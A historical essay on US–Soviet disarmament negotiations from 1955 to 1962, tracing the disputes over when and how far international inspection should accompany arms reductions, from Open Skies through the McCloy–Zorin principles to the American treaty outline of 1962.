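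Moscow might still have refused to sign. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, note that a conciliatory position on disarmament also helped to relax tension with the West, so the Soviet leaders may have adopted it with no intention of accepting serious inspection. They did not think the evidence could settle the question. Evangelista's "close" also needs qualifying, because the two sides had agreed on numbers and timing but not on where inspectors could go. Even if Washington had wanted a treaty, it would still have had to resolve that disagreement. But the American government ended the talks before anyone could find out whether Moscow would give way on access.

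### Open Skies

On 21 July Eisenhower proposed at Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Neither country would have to give up any weapons. The proposal was meant to reassure both that no great surprise attack was coming, and the Western leaders said that such measures would lead to disarmament later.

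Because the offer set no limits on arms, there was little to cheat on. McDonnell notes that a government could break the agreement only by turning back flights or denying them ground services, which the other side would notice at once. The difficulty was that the flights would expose each country's territory to the other's observation.

Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, rejected Open Skies at the buffet that evening. He said it would only let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Zhukov agreed, although he had told Eisenhower the day before that inspecting large installations was entirely possible. Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft in that conversation. Bulganin made the rejection official on 4 August.

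Khrushchev's objection was sound, and Eisenhower's remarks support it. Over breakfast on 20 July, Eisenhower had told his British guests that the Russians already knew where the American installations were, so he did not feel that the United States would lose anything. The Americans knew much less about the Soviet Union. Their aircraft could take photographs at an angle while flying along its borders, but these showed little of the interior. Photographs of the interior would have helped the Americans choose targets for nuclear weapons. The offer also left out America's NATO allies, so Soviet aircraft could not have photographed American bases in Europe.

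The proposal grew out of a June meeting at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, where specialists discussed how to exploit the weaknesses of the Communist bloc before the summit. It appealed to Washington whether or not Moscow accepted, since a refusal would make the Soviet leaders look unwilling to work for peace. McDonnell nevertheless believes that Eisenhower meant it and would have regarded acceptance as a triumph. That is plausible, since a president can sincerely want to reduce the danger of war and still prefer a method that requires little of his own country.

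The Western leaders also made a fair criticism of the Soviet alternative, saying that fixed posts were not enough to guard against surprise attack. A post at one airfield would give no warning of bombers leaving another. Aircraft could survey any area, which made them better at both giving warning and finding targets. Each government had offered the kind of openness that required it to give up less.

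### A small cut for a little inspection

By 1957 the Americans were prepared to begin reductions under partial inspection. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, Stassen proposed to his Soviet counterpart, Zorin, that each country first cut its forces to 2.5 million men. If that went well, the United States would negotiate a second cut to no less than 2.1 million. If inspection then expanded satisfactorily, a further cut might follow, but not below 1.7 million. Stassen said the first cut was modest largely because Moscow did not want comprehensive inspection at the outset.

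The Soviet Union had proposed to reduce armaments by 15 per cent in this first step. Stassen replied that under partial inspection nobody could know the total to which the 15 per cent applied. He proposed that each side offer a list of particular weapons in particular quantities, and that the two bargain over the lists. The Soviet Union would then not have to declare its total, which he knew it was reluctant to do. Both sides would deliver the agreed weapons to depots under international supervision. All the listed weapons had to date from after the Second World War, so that neither side could hand in obsolete ones.

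This was a clever way around the dispute over retained armaments, since inspectors would need to count only what reached the depots. Each side can tolerate not knowing how much the other has left while both keep most of their forces, but this uncertainty becomes dangerous as the numbers fall, so Stassen tied the later cuts to wider inspection.

Stassen's terms on nuclear weapons put a halt to testing before inspection, but an end to production after it. All parties would stop testing for ten months as soon as the treaty took effect, while they were still designing and installing the system to detect tests. Stassen accepted this because waiting for the system also had disadvantages. In return he wanted an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. Inspectors would be in place by 1 March 1959, and production for weapons would stop a month later or as soon as possible after that.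 So Washington, which usually wanted verification first, was willing to let a limit start before inspection if the limit was temporary.

He also promised that inspection would not mean managing either country's atomic industry. Inspectors would account for material at the plants and stockpiles, a much lighter scheme than the international ownership the Western majority had demanded in 1948.

The two sides still disagreed about which territory to open. Moscow had offered a zone for aerial inspection that covered 32 per cent of the Soviet Union and 77 per cent of the United States, which were roughly equal areas because the Soviet Union was so much larger. Stassen objected that the Soviet part was relatively undeveloped and held relatively few forces, while the American part contained nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant and many large air bases. He wanted the zones to be comparable in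 military importance as well as in size. Each side had a formula that it could call fair but that would have revealed more about the other side.

On 29 August the four Western governments presented joint proposals. The United Nations record of the closing discussions shows that one delegate hoped Moscow would study them and the Subcommittee could meet again on 1 October, but the Subcommittee never met again.

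### General and complete disarmament in four years

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959, Khrushchev took a different approach and proposed general and complete disarmament within four years. The full declaration, reprinted in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986), divides the programme into three stages.

In the first stage the United States, the Soviet Union and China would each cut their forces to 1.7 million men, the lowest figure Stassen had mentioned in 1957. Britain and France would cut theirs to 650,000 each, and all five would reduce their armaments to match. In the second stage states would disband the rest of their forces and close all bases on foreign soil. They would destroy their nuclear weapons, missiles and military aircraft only in the third stage, when they would also abolish their war ministries and general staffs and end military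 research.

Khrushchev's programme of 1959 nearly reversed the order of Gromyko's 1946 proposal, which called for atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months. The United States could have kept its nuclear weapons until the end, but by then it would have had no army or overseas bases. The Soviet Union changed the order again in its draft treaty of 1962, which moved the elimination of the means of delivering nuclear weapons to the first stage.

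Under the declaration, an international body would supervise each measure. Its inspections would expand with each stage of disarmament, and it would have free access to everything subject to control only when disarmament was complete. The declaration also allowed for aerial photography, which Eisenhower had wanted as a first step but Moscow now associated with the final, complete form of control. The timetable was binding, and no state could suspend the programme or attach new conditions to it.

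Khrushchev defended this order by arguing that inspectors who arrive before any disarmament can only gather intelligence. "We are in favour of genuine disarmament under control," he said, "but we are against control without disarmament." He later repeated the argument to McCloy.

The Soviet government also pointed out that the same plants and materials serve both civilian nuclear power and bombs, so inspectors who wanted to rule out cheating would need access to a very large number of plants. The declaration compared this to a foreign trusteeship over much of a country's economy. No state would agree to this while states distrusted one another, and a government that did not want to disarm could always demand more inspection than the others would accept. The Soviet government suspected that governments making such demands would not accept them at home either.

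Khrushchev thought partial disarmament could not solve this, because states would still have reason to hide the weapons they kept. Only complete disarmament would leave them with "nothing to hide from each other".

The first half of the argument is stronger. Open Skies had shown that inspection without limits could help one side more than the other, and the American president had said so privately. But Moscow did not apply the principle strictly. The control posts it proposed in 1955 would have opened at the start of the programme. If the West was not ready for complete disarmament, the declaration also offered a control and inspection zone and cuts in foreign troops in Western Europe. The Soviet leaders could evidently accept inspection while armies still existed, provided it was narrow enough.

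The second half holds only for a state that obeys the treaty and so has nothing to hide at the end. A state that had kept 50 missiles would have a great deal to hide, and because it would by then be the only one with missiles, it could turn the inspectors away and no other state could force it to admit them. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to be able to catch cheating during the earlier stages, when the other states still had forces and could stop disarming. The inspectors would then have to check what states kept as well as what they destroyed.

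Critics soon complained that the new programme did not provide for effective control. Later in the same session the Soviet delegate told the Assembly that nothing could be further from the truth. He quoted Khrushchev's promise at a press conference in Washington that each stage of disarmament would have its own stage of control, with foreign representatives in "the areas susceptible of control under the agreement". He left the scope of inspection at each stage to future negotiations. The promise contradicted the view that Moscow wanted no inspectors until the fourth year, but it left open whether inspectors could look for weapons outside the agreed areas.

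The harder objection came from the Soviet Union's own statement of May 1955. If governments could hide nuclear weapons from any inspector, even inspectors with free access at the end of Khrushchev's programme might not find them. Khrushchev recommended the 1955 proposals to the Assembly as a sound basis for partial measures, but he did not discuss what they had said about hidden bombs.

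## The McCloy–Zorin principles of September 1961 and the sentence left out

For a year after the Soviet Union walked out of the Ten-Nation Committee in June 1960, the US and Soviet governments could not agree on where to resume talks or what to discuss. In March 1961 they told the UN General Assembly that they would exchange views. McCloy and Zorin then held 25 sessions, in Washington from 19 to 30 June, in Moscow from 17 to 29 July and in New York from 6 to 19 September.

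The summer of 1961 was a bad time to negotiate disarmament. Khrushchev intended to sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which surrounded West Berlin, and maintained that the treaty would end the Western powers' occupation rights in the city. In July Kennedy announced an increase in American forces. In August East Germany built the Berlin Wall, and at the end of that month the Soviet Union broke a moratorium on nuclear tests. Even so, the American and Soviet governments published a joint statement of eight principles on 20 September.

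### What to discuss first

McCloy wanted to begin with procedure, mainly which states should attend the next conference, while Zorin wanted to begin with the content of a disarmament programme. McCloy still handed over a short draft of principles on the first day. The State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19* reproduces the draft, which already contained most of the rule on stages that both governments signed in September.

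By the end of the Washington round, Zorin and McCloy were arguing about whether small steps could go ahead by themselves. Zorin wanted one treaty for complete disarmament, with a time limit for the whole programme. McCloy was willing to work towards one treaty but wanted governments to carry out smaller measures as soon as they agreed on them. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, Zorin feared that these isolated measures would bring "control over armaments" and distract from disarmament. He offered to accept any controls the Americans asked for if they accepted the Soviet programme.

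### Khrushchev and McCloy, 26 and 27 July

During the Moscow round, McCloy flew south to see Khrushchev. They talked for most of two days, but the American ambassador's report, *Telegram 308 from Moscow, July 28* (Thompson, 1961), says 90 per cent of the conversation was about Berlin. The Soviet note-takers' *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961) shows that the two men turned to disarmament late on the first day.

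Khrushchev had been demanding that a "troika" of Western, communist and neutral officials run the UN and the inspection of a test ban. The Americans feared that this would let one member block an inspection. But Khrushchev now said that under general and complete disarmament there should be no troika, no veto and no forbidden territory, and that inspectors should have access to every factory and scientific institution. McCloy asked whether he meant at the end of the process. "No, in the process of disarmament," Khrushchev replied, because otherwise a cheat could deceive the states that were honestly disarming. McCloy called this an interesting statement and said he should think about it.

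McCloy then used algebra to explain the problem of retained armaments. Inspectors who watch a country destroy *b* weapons cannot work out how many remain unless they know it started with *a*. He also compared disarmament to ridding a dog of fleas, where one wants to be sure no new ones will appear. Khrushchev said he was in favour of catching the fleas and counting them.

But he did not believe that anyone could count another country's nuclear bombs or find the hidden ones, which had been the Soviet position since May 1955. He proposed destroying every missile, launch pad, aircraft and base that could deliver a bomb, after which the bombs would no longer matter. McCloy objected that a country could hide missiles too, in a forest or in rocky mountains, and that in a disarmed world one hidden bomb would matter enormously.

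Khrushchev's solution makes inspection simpler once disarmament is complete. If a treaty bans all missiles, any missile inspectors find is a violation, and there are no retained missiles to count. That may be why he could promise complete inspection so freely. But his solution does not help during the years when both sides may lawfully keep some missiles, which is the period McCloy was asking about.

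Khrushchev read Kennedy's speech on Berlin before he and McCloy met again, and he began the second day by complaining that the president had "sort of tentatively declared war on us". When he returned to disarmament, he was more restrictive. In the *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, he repeated that control must match the stage and added that nobody should "poke his nose" into what belongs to the next one. Besides citing espionage, he argued that if inspectors saw everything at the start, their government might revise its view of the balance of forces and lose interest in disarming.

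He would accept inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields, much as in 1955, but he would let nobody near Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases abroad. This refusal concerned preliminary steps to reduce tension, so it did not strictly contradict what he had said about general and complete disarmament. But it suggests how much inspection he would accept if the Americans wanted it with only partial disarmament, as they usually proposed.

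McCloy also suggested a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and under water, which would not need a network of inspection posts. Khrushchev tied any test ban to general disarmament and pointed out that France was still testing. He said his weapon designers were pressing him to resume testing, and the Soviet Union did so about a month later.

### The American amendments

Zorin gave McCloy a Soviet draft of principles for his journey back. In the State Department's *Telegram 305 from Moscow, July 28*, the American embassy warned that the draft would have great appeal in the United States, and that Washington could no longer accuse Moscow of refusing to discuss principles. The embassy suggested amendments, several of them to the paragraph on control, and most remained in the September principles.

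| Point in paragraph 6 | Soviet draft, July | Joint statement, September |
|---|---|---|
| How much control | It must "correspond to the extent, scope and nature of" the measures | It depends on "the requirements for verification of" the measures |
| When control is most thorough | "Under the conditions" of general and complete disarmament | "During and after the implementation" of it |
| Where inspectors may go | "Free access" | "Unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary" for effective verification |

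The change in the first row directly affects the order of steps. Under the Soviet wording, a small cut would bring a small amount of inspection. The American wording makes the amount depend on what inspectors need to check the cut, and checking even a small percentage cut may require counting the whole force. The change in the second row extended the most thorough control to the period of disarmament itself, an extension Khrushchev had accepted in conversation two days earlier.

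Oddly, the Americans, who were asking for more inspection, added the words "as necessary" to a Soviet offer of free access. They may have wanted to protect their own sites from inspectors who had no reason to be there. The two sides later argued about the phrase.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred a recess to more bargaining in Moscow. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode says he doubted that further work would produce agreement, wanted time to consult allies, and thought the president needed to hear about Khrushchev. Zorin regretted stopping after a week of meetings. According to the State Department's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 29*, he added that the Soviets could not negotiate with themselves.

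### The eight principles

US officials expected little from the September round. The State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2* told the delegation to make no unnecessary concessions, because the new Soviet tests had left Moscow in a weak position with public opinion. It called an agreement on principles in those circumstances "a sham rather than reality". The department's *Telegram 566 to USUN, September 16* shows that officials were still planning for a General Assembly without an agreement. Two days later the delegation reported that Zorin had accepted the whole American draft except for one sentence.

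The first three paragraphs of the statement that Zorin and Stevenson sent to the Assembly describe the goal. States would no longer use war to settle international problems and would have reliable procedures for settling disputes peacefully. They would eliminate all weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, disband their armies, close their bases and end military training and spending. The forces they kept for internal order would have to be non-nuclear. Paragraph 7 deals with the UN peace force and the settlement of disputes.

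In paragraph 8, McCloy got most of what he had asked for in June. It allowed governments to agree on early measures and carry them out before they had agreed on the whole programme, as long as these measures would form part of it and did not delay the rest.

The rules on order are in paragraphs 4, 5 and 6. Paragraph 4 required a time limit for each measure and each stage. A new stage could start only when the last one was verified as complete and any extra inspection for the new one was ready, though paragraph 4 required that readiness only "when appropriate".

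Paragraph 4 included both the timetable Moscow had always wanted and a condition that could delay it, as Washington had always wanted. It gave no rule for what should happen if the deadline passed before the inspectors were ready. Neither McCloy's draft of 19 June nor the final text specified who would decide that the conditions were met, so the Americans, who had once wanted an inspection body to decide, do not seem to have pressed the point that summer.

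The delegations also dropped the explicit requirement that inspection arrangements for the next stage be agreed. The American draft of 2 September required them to be "agreed and, when appropriate, ready to operate", while the final text required only that they be ready. In practice governments would still have to agree on them at some point, but the earlier wording would have been more useful to a state that wanted to stall.

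Paragraph 5 required disarmament measures to be balanced so that no state or group of states could gain a military advantage at any stage. The requirement was unobjectionable, but nobody had defined "military advantage", so each government could cite the paragraph against the other's proposals. Zorin did so within two months.

Paragraph 6 called for strict international control over all disarmament measures "from beginning to end", enough to give "firm assurance" that everyone was honouring their obligations. An International Disarmament Organization, an inspection body within the UN framework, would carry out this control. The Soviet Union had thus agreed to inspection from the first day of disarmament, by inspectors whose access no government could veto, and the two sides now had a common text on at least the timing of inspection.

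### The missing sentence

The sentence that Zorin refused was at the end of paragraph 6. It would have required inspectors to make sure both that agreed reductions took place and that retained forces and armaments stayed within agreed levels at every stage. McCloy had explained the point to Khrushchev in July. But the sentence does not appear in the legible text of the 2 September draft, so the Americans may have added it shortly before they presented their final version on 14 September.

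In their telegram of 18 September, McCloy and Dean recommended dropping the sentence. If the United States refused an agreement over one sentence, after Moscow had accepted the rest of the American draft, it might appear to be "seeking a pretext to avoid agreement". The refusal would also look strange because Washington had said for months that it would negotiate without any agreed principles. They also saw an advantage in a joint statement, which would end the Soviet monopoly on the slogan of general and complete disarmament and give it "a distinctly American twist".

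They thought they could protect the American position in other ways. The delegation had already given Zorin a memorandum on the subject, which it could file with the UN. McCloy would restate the demand in a formal letter. The preamble to the new American disarmament plan, which Kennedy was about to announce, contained the same demand, and American speakers could repeat it in the Assembly.

Leaving the sentence out was sensible diplomacy, since the alternative was probably no statement at all. But anyone who later compared the drafts would see that the Americans had explicitly asked for inspection of retained armaments and then signed without it. The letter was meant to keep readers from concluding that the Americans had dropped the demand, but it could only record Washington's view and did not oblige Moscow to share it.

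Rusk told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that he could "live with it" but that the press would need careful briefing, since this was neither a disarmament agreement nor a plan. He was no more enthusiastic in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk, Thomas Schoenbaum, and Louis Sohn* (Rusk, Rusk and colleagues, 1985), where he recalled that George Marshall used to warn diplomats against agreements in principle, saying that the parties to one had not really agreed on anything.

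On 20 September, the day they issued the joint statement, McCloy and Zorin exchanged letters disagreeing about what inspectors could look at. McCloy called inspection of retained forces "a key element in the United States position", and Zorin replied that his government opposed control over armaments. Diplomats in New York still considered the statement a major breakthrough, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks*, although the two powers could not yet say who should attend the next conference.

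### Two readings of paragraph 6

An American could read paragraph 6 as already requiring what the missing sentence spelled out. If a treaty obliges a state to cut its missiles to 70, nobody has firm assurance that it has done so until someone counts what it has left. Inspectors may go to all places "as necessary" for effective verification, which on this reading includes the bases where the remaining missiles are.

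A Soviet official could point out that the paragraph concerns control over "disarmament measures". If a state destroys 30 missiles and keeps 70, only the destruction is a disarmament measure. Inspectors have access to whatever they need to verify that measure, which means the place where the state destroys the missiles. The official could add that the Americans would not have needed another sentence if the paragraph had already covered the other 70.

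The American reading fits a treaty that sets ceilings, and the Soviet reading fits a treaty that only lists weapons for destruction. The delegates had thus left the choice between the two readings to whoever drafted the treaty.

The dispute resumed in public on 15 November, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961). Zorin said that inspectors could go wherever their duties required, without any veto, but that they must control only disarmament, not the forces a state kept. Anything more, he said, would be "a legalized espionage system" and would help states with aggressive intentions. He also said that control in the Soviet programme corresponded to "the scope and nature of the disarmament measures". That was close to the July wording that the Americans had replaced, so the Soviet government still held its earlier view even though it had accepted the new phrase.

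He then used paragraph 5 to attack the American plan. He said the only practical disarmament in the plan's first stage would be a cut to 2.1 million men on each side, while inspectors would cover all the remaining forces, the nuclear industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons. Moments later he complained that the same stage would weaken the Soviet Union's delivery vehicles and leave American bases abroad untouched, so he evidently did not think only the manpower cut mattered. He also told the committee that everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead in delivery vehicles. In fact the United States was well ahead, as inspectors counting retained missiles would have discovered.

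Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, answered that the weapons a state kept were the ones it could use to attack. Under the Soviet system, he argued, inspectors might watch a government destroy obsolete equipment while it built two new weapons for every one it scrapped, so its arsenal could be larger at the end of the first stage than at the beginning. Such a buildup would be harder if the first stage also banned production and inspectors could look for secret factories, but Stevenson understood the Soviet position to exclude current production from inspection as well.

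Zorin said that Moscow had offered to let the Western powers write the control system themselves, and that they had declined. The offer applied only if they first accepted the Soviet programme, with its sequence of reductions. Still, they might have learned something by drafting such a system and seeing whether Moscow would sign it. Washington instead looked for a way to check retained armaments without opening the whole country at once, and in 1962 it proposed inspection by zones.

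## The American outline of April 1962

The Soviet Union submitted a complete draft treaty on the second day of the Geneva conference, in March 1962. The Americans had brought only the general programme that Kennedy had announced the previous September. On 18 April they submitted an outline of a treaty, less formal than the Soviet draft but with the same goal, general and complete disarmament. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) opens with a statement in which Kennedy calls the outline the most comprehensive and specific series of disarmament proposals that any country had made.

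The outline was specific about missiles, tanks and soldiers but much less so about nuclear warheads. Two weeks earlier, Kennedy's aide Kaysen had warned in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, April 5* that officials were not ready to define the American position concretely in several important areas. They could submit general terms and settle the details later, but he feared the delegates might then be drawn into positions Washington did not want.

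### The three stages

Stevenson (1962), in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, gives the full text, which works out as follows.

| | Stage I | Stage II | Stage III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Three years | To be agreed |
| Major armaments | Cut by 30 per cent | Cut by half of what is left | Eliminated, except arms for internal order |
| A stock of 1,000 missiles | 700 | 350 | 0 |
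| American and Soviet forces | 2.1 million each | 1.05 million each | Forces for internal order, and men for a UN Peace Force |
| Nuclear weapons | No more fissile material for weapons; a study of how to reduce stockpiles | Reduction to "minimum levels", then registration | Elimination |
| Military bases | No closures | Agreed bases close | The rest close, except those for internal order |

The 30 per cent cut covered ten categories of armament, from intercontinental missiles and heavy bombers to tanks, artillery and warships. Each state would declare its weapons by type, so the United States would list its B-52 bombers separately from its Atlas and Titan missiles. States that joined only at Stage II would cut their major armaments by 65 per cent in that stage, which would also reduce a stock of 1,000 to 350.

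Officials had disagreed about whether to cut everything at once. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the first stage to concentrate on strategic delivery vehicles. *Memorandum from Kaysen for the Record, March 1* (1962) records that Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara preferred a 30 per cent cut across the board. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave two reasons for linking strategic and conventional cuts in *Memorandum from Wiesner to President Kennedy, March 6*. He doubted that the United States should cut its strategic forces while the Soviet Union kept its conventional advantage, and he thought inspection would be simpler if the agreement did not leave out large categories of weapons. Kennedy approved the across-the-board cut on March 6.

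### One year of reductions

A state with 1,000 missiles of one type would begin the first year of Stage I by declaring that number to the International Disarmament Organization. In the first part of the year it would move 100 missiles to depots under the organization's supervision, and in the second part it would destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses. It would have 900 missiles after the first year, 800 after the second and 700 after the third.

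The outline would cut fixed launching pads along with their missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Wiesner proposed this shortly before the Americans submitted the outline, because he understood that the Soviet Union had built spare medium-range missiles for each pad. If the treaty cut only missiles, the Soviet Union could keep refilling its pads and fire as large a first salvo as before. A CIA official added that missiles were easier to hide than pads.

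States could keep producing weapons during Stage I, within allowances still to be agreed, but would have to destroy an extra weapon for each new one. A state that built 20 missiles in the first year would therefore destroy 120 instead of 100 and still finish with 900. For larger aircraft and longer-range missiles, total destructive capability would also have to fall by 10 per cent a year, so that a state could not offset the loss in numbers with greater explosive power. By the beginning of Stage II, production would stop except for spare parts.

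Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told colleagues that the main purpose of the production allowance was to let the United States reverse course if Stage I did not work. He was willing to keep the allowance low. Officials discussed a ceiling "substantially lower than 10 percent a year" but did not settle the matter.

The allowance also made the plan easy to attack. Conger (1962), in *Memorandum from Conger to Committee of Principals, April 6*, circulated a paper from Foster to the president. In it, Foster acknowledged that the United States was "vulnerable to charges of insufficiency", because it would cut strategic vehicles by only 30 per cent while replacing old B-47 bombers with new Minuteman and Polaris missiles. Foster also raised the possibility of handing over some long-range vehicles during the talks and destroying them if Moscow matched the number, but the outline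 did not include this.

An American amendment of 6 August partly met the criticism. States would have to destroy a weapon of the same type for each new one they built, so they could no longer scrap bombers to offset new missiles. They also could not test or produce new types of weapons or expand their factories. This gave up much of the freedom to modernise that Foster had argued for in the spring.

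### What inspectors could see

| Stage | Open to inspectors |
|---|---|
| Stage I | Depots and the destruction of weapons; declared arms factories and test sites; plants able to produce fissile material; rockets before launch; selected zones of each country |
| Stage II | All of this and more zones; declared stocks of fissile material; chemical and biological weapons facilities; the closure of bases; the remaining nuclear weapons, for registration in the last six months |
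| Stage III | All territory by the end of the stage, with inspection continuing afterwards |

The outline also called for observation posts in Stage I at ports, railway centres, highways, river crossings and air bases, similar to those the Soviet Union had proposed in 1955. To check the weapons that states kept, the United States proposed inspection by zone. Each state would declare how many weapons it had in each zone but would reveal their exact locations only after other states had chosen that zone for inspection.

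The label "verification-first" only partly fits this plan. The International Disarmament Organization and the first year of cuts would both begin on the day the treaty took effect. A preparatory commission would work between signature and entry into force, but nobody had to certify that the inspection system worked before the first missiles went to the depots. Inspectors would see only some of the zones during the first year, so they could not be sure that a declared stock of 1,000 was complete. The Americans could tolerate this because each side would still have 90 per cent of its declared weapons.

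The label better describes what inspectors could examine. From Stage I, they would check that retained weapons and forces did not exceed agreed levels, as the sentence Zorin had refused in September would have required. States would also have to disclose a good deal before destroying anything, including the location and capacity of every plant that could produce fissile material. For nuclear warheads, the plan did put verification first, since governments would study how to verify reductions before making any.

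In their comments on the outline, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) wanted a stricter order. They described the initial phase as a trial in which the Soviet Union must "conclusively demonstrate good faith", and they wanted the later part of Stage I to depend on the result. The outline contained no such checkpoint until the third year was nearly over. The Chiefs also had "grave misgivings" about relying on an international inspection body after similar bodies had failed in Korea, Vietnam and Laos.

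### Moving from one stage to the next

During the last three months of Stage I, the Control Council, the disarmament organization's governing body, would check whether the parties had done everything the stage required and made all preparations for Stage II, and whether all militarily significant states had joined the treaty. Any permanent member of the Control Council that thought a condition was unmet could have the stage extended by up to three months. If a permanent member still objected after that, the question would go to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

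These conditions went beyond the McCloy–Zorin principles. The United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) reprints those principles, under which a new stage had to wait only for the completion of the last one and for any "additional verification arrangements". The American outline dropped the word "verification", so any unfinished preparation, including an agreement on the UN Peace Force, could hold up Stage II.

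The membership rule also gave countries outside the treaty leverage over it. *Memorandum from Fisher to Kaysen, March 13* recorded that the United States was prepared to carry out at least the first stage without Communist China. Stage II could hardly begin without China, which was plainly a militarily significant state. But China was not represented in Geneva, and the United States did not recognise its government.

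The Romanian delegate, Macovescu, attacked the procedure on 5 June. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Forty-Ninth Meeting* (1962), he said that it gave any big power that wanted to end disarmament and resume the arms race many chances to do so. He added that the move to Stage II depended on studies and other matters of subjective judgement.

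His argument had force, because a reluctant government could use the phrase "all preparations" to find something missing. The Soviet draft also required a decision by the International Disarmament Organization before each new stage. But under the text that Zorin and Dean (1962) sent to the UN in *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen*, the organization would decide only whether the parties had carried out and verified the previous measures and prepared the next inspections.

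On 8 August the United States amended its procedure. Stevenson circulated the change to all UN members on 9 November, along with the amendment on production. The Control Council would now decide by a two-thirds majority that had to include both the United States and the Soviet Union, "in the light of specified criteria" that the text did not give. If the vote failed, the stage could continue for up to three more months before the council voted again, but the amendment did not provide for a second failed vote.

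This took the Security Council out of the procedure, so three of its five permanent members lost the veto they would have had there. It did not answer Macovescu's objection, because either of the two main powers could still stop the programme by itself. Baruch had fought the veto in 1946 because it could protect a state that cheated. A veto over the next stage can also protect a state that has obeyed the treaty, by letting it refuse to disarm further when it does not trust its partner. No voting rule could reliably separate that motive from plain reluctance to disarm.

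### The debate in Geneva

Macovescu's other main complaint was that the plan had no overall time limit. The Soviet draft promised complete disarmament in four years. Foster had said of the last American stage that "we are not wise enough to appraise how long that will be". Arthur Dean, the American delegate, thought it premature to put a limit in the opening part of the treaty. This surprised India's delegate, Arthur Lall, who thought delegations from all sides had accepted the idea of a limit. The Italian delegate, Cavalletti, had suggested in April that the overall limit would be the sum of the limits for each stage.

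The American outline would have worked if every stage had had a time limit, but it set limits only for Stages I and II. It set none for Stage III, when states were to give up their last nuclear weapons and most of their remaining conventional ones. Macovescu argued that nobody could verify an obligation without knowing when it fell due, but this objection applied only to Stage III.

The non-aligned criticism about warheads gave the Americans the most trouble. On 1 June Lall pointed out that the plan would cut delivery vehicles and conventional arms by 30 per cent in the first stage but would not cut nuclear weapons themselves. Dean replied that a state with fewer missiles and bombers could deliver fewer bombs. He argued that this reasoning would not hold if states destroyed all their delivery vehicles at once, because converted airliners would then become useful as bombers.

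Dean also said that the United States did not yet know whether anyone could verify cuts in warheads during Stage I. This seems to have been the real reason, since Fisher had given the same explanation privately in March. Dean offered to have experts study the problem before anyone signed the treaty.

The United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each transfer 50,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses. Some delegates thought this was too little, because a state could take it from surplus stocks without dismantling any bombs. Dean said the figure was not sacred and invited Zorin to name a larger one.

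American officials had heard a different objection in private. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Discussion, March 28*, written by CIA director John McCone, records reports from some neutrals that 50,000 kilograms was the entire Soviet stock. If so, Zorin could hardly have asked for a larger transfer, and an equal one would have left the Soviet Union with no such uranium for weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, March 7* (1962), Foster wanted the United States to give up 60,000 kilograms against a Soviet 40,000, but General Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs opposed any such offer. The officials settled on equal amounts as an opening position.

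Zorin asked what percentage of nuclear weapons the United States would eliminate in Stage II. He said Dean could not answer because the plan gave no figure and covered only fissile material. The outline did specify only "agreed percentages", but his point about fissile material was less fair, because states would also have to destroy the other components of any weapon from which they removed the material.

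The argument over fissile material revived the old dispute about "control over armaments." By Dean's account, the Soviet delegation held that inspecting the plants that made the material would amount to control over the whole Soviet nuclear arms industry, because a state could still make new bombs from its existing stocks. Dean replied that bombs were assembled in separate factories, which the United States did not propose to inspect in Stage I. He also noted that Moscow accepted full inspection of other plants that shut down.

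This addressed the fear of losing weapon designs well, but the outline would still have required the Soviet Union to list the location and capacity of every plant that could produce fissile material. Keeping its assembly plants secret would have done little to reassure a government worried about revealing targets.

The delegates also argued about whether the future UN Peace Force should have nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to leave the question open. Lall and the Czechoslovak delegate, Hajek, asked who would make the bombs if no state was allowed to have any. Dean said that the force might need them if someone turned out to have kept nuclear arms. That worry was reasonable, since hidden bombs would be hard to find, but it also suggested that the Americans did not expect even Stage III's complete inspection to find everything.

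### What Washington expected

The leading American officials do not seem to have expected Moscow to accept the plan. At the 6 March meeting where Kennedy approved the 30 per cent cut, Rusk said the political situation had to improve before anyone could expect progress on disarmament. After talks with Gromyko in Geneva, he told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union would allow inspection only of discarded arms. McCone summed up Rusk's view of the prospects as "in no way sanguine or hopeful". Rusk saw more chance of limited agreements on surprise attack, outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons.

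McCone recorded that Usachev, the main Soviet expert on disarmament treaties, had said privately that his government considered the United States the stronger power. In another conversation the Americans heard that Moscow could not risk proposals like theirs because the United States had more missiles. An equal percentage cut keeps the ratio between two forces the same, but it can leave the weaker side with too few missiles to be sure that enough would survive an attack. Kennedy and Rusk asked McCone to have all the intelligence on Soviet strength checked. Three weeks later the Americans submitted the plan with the 30 per cent cut intact.

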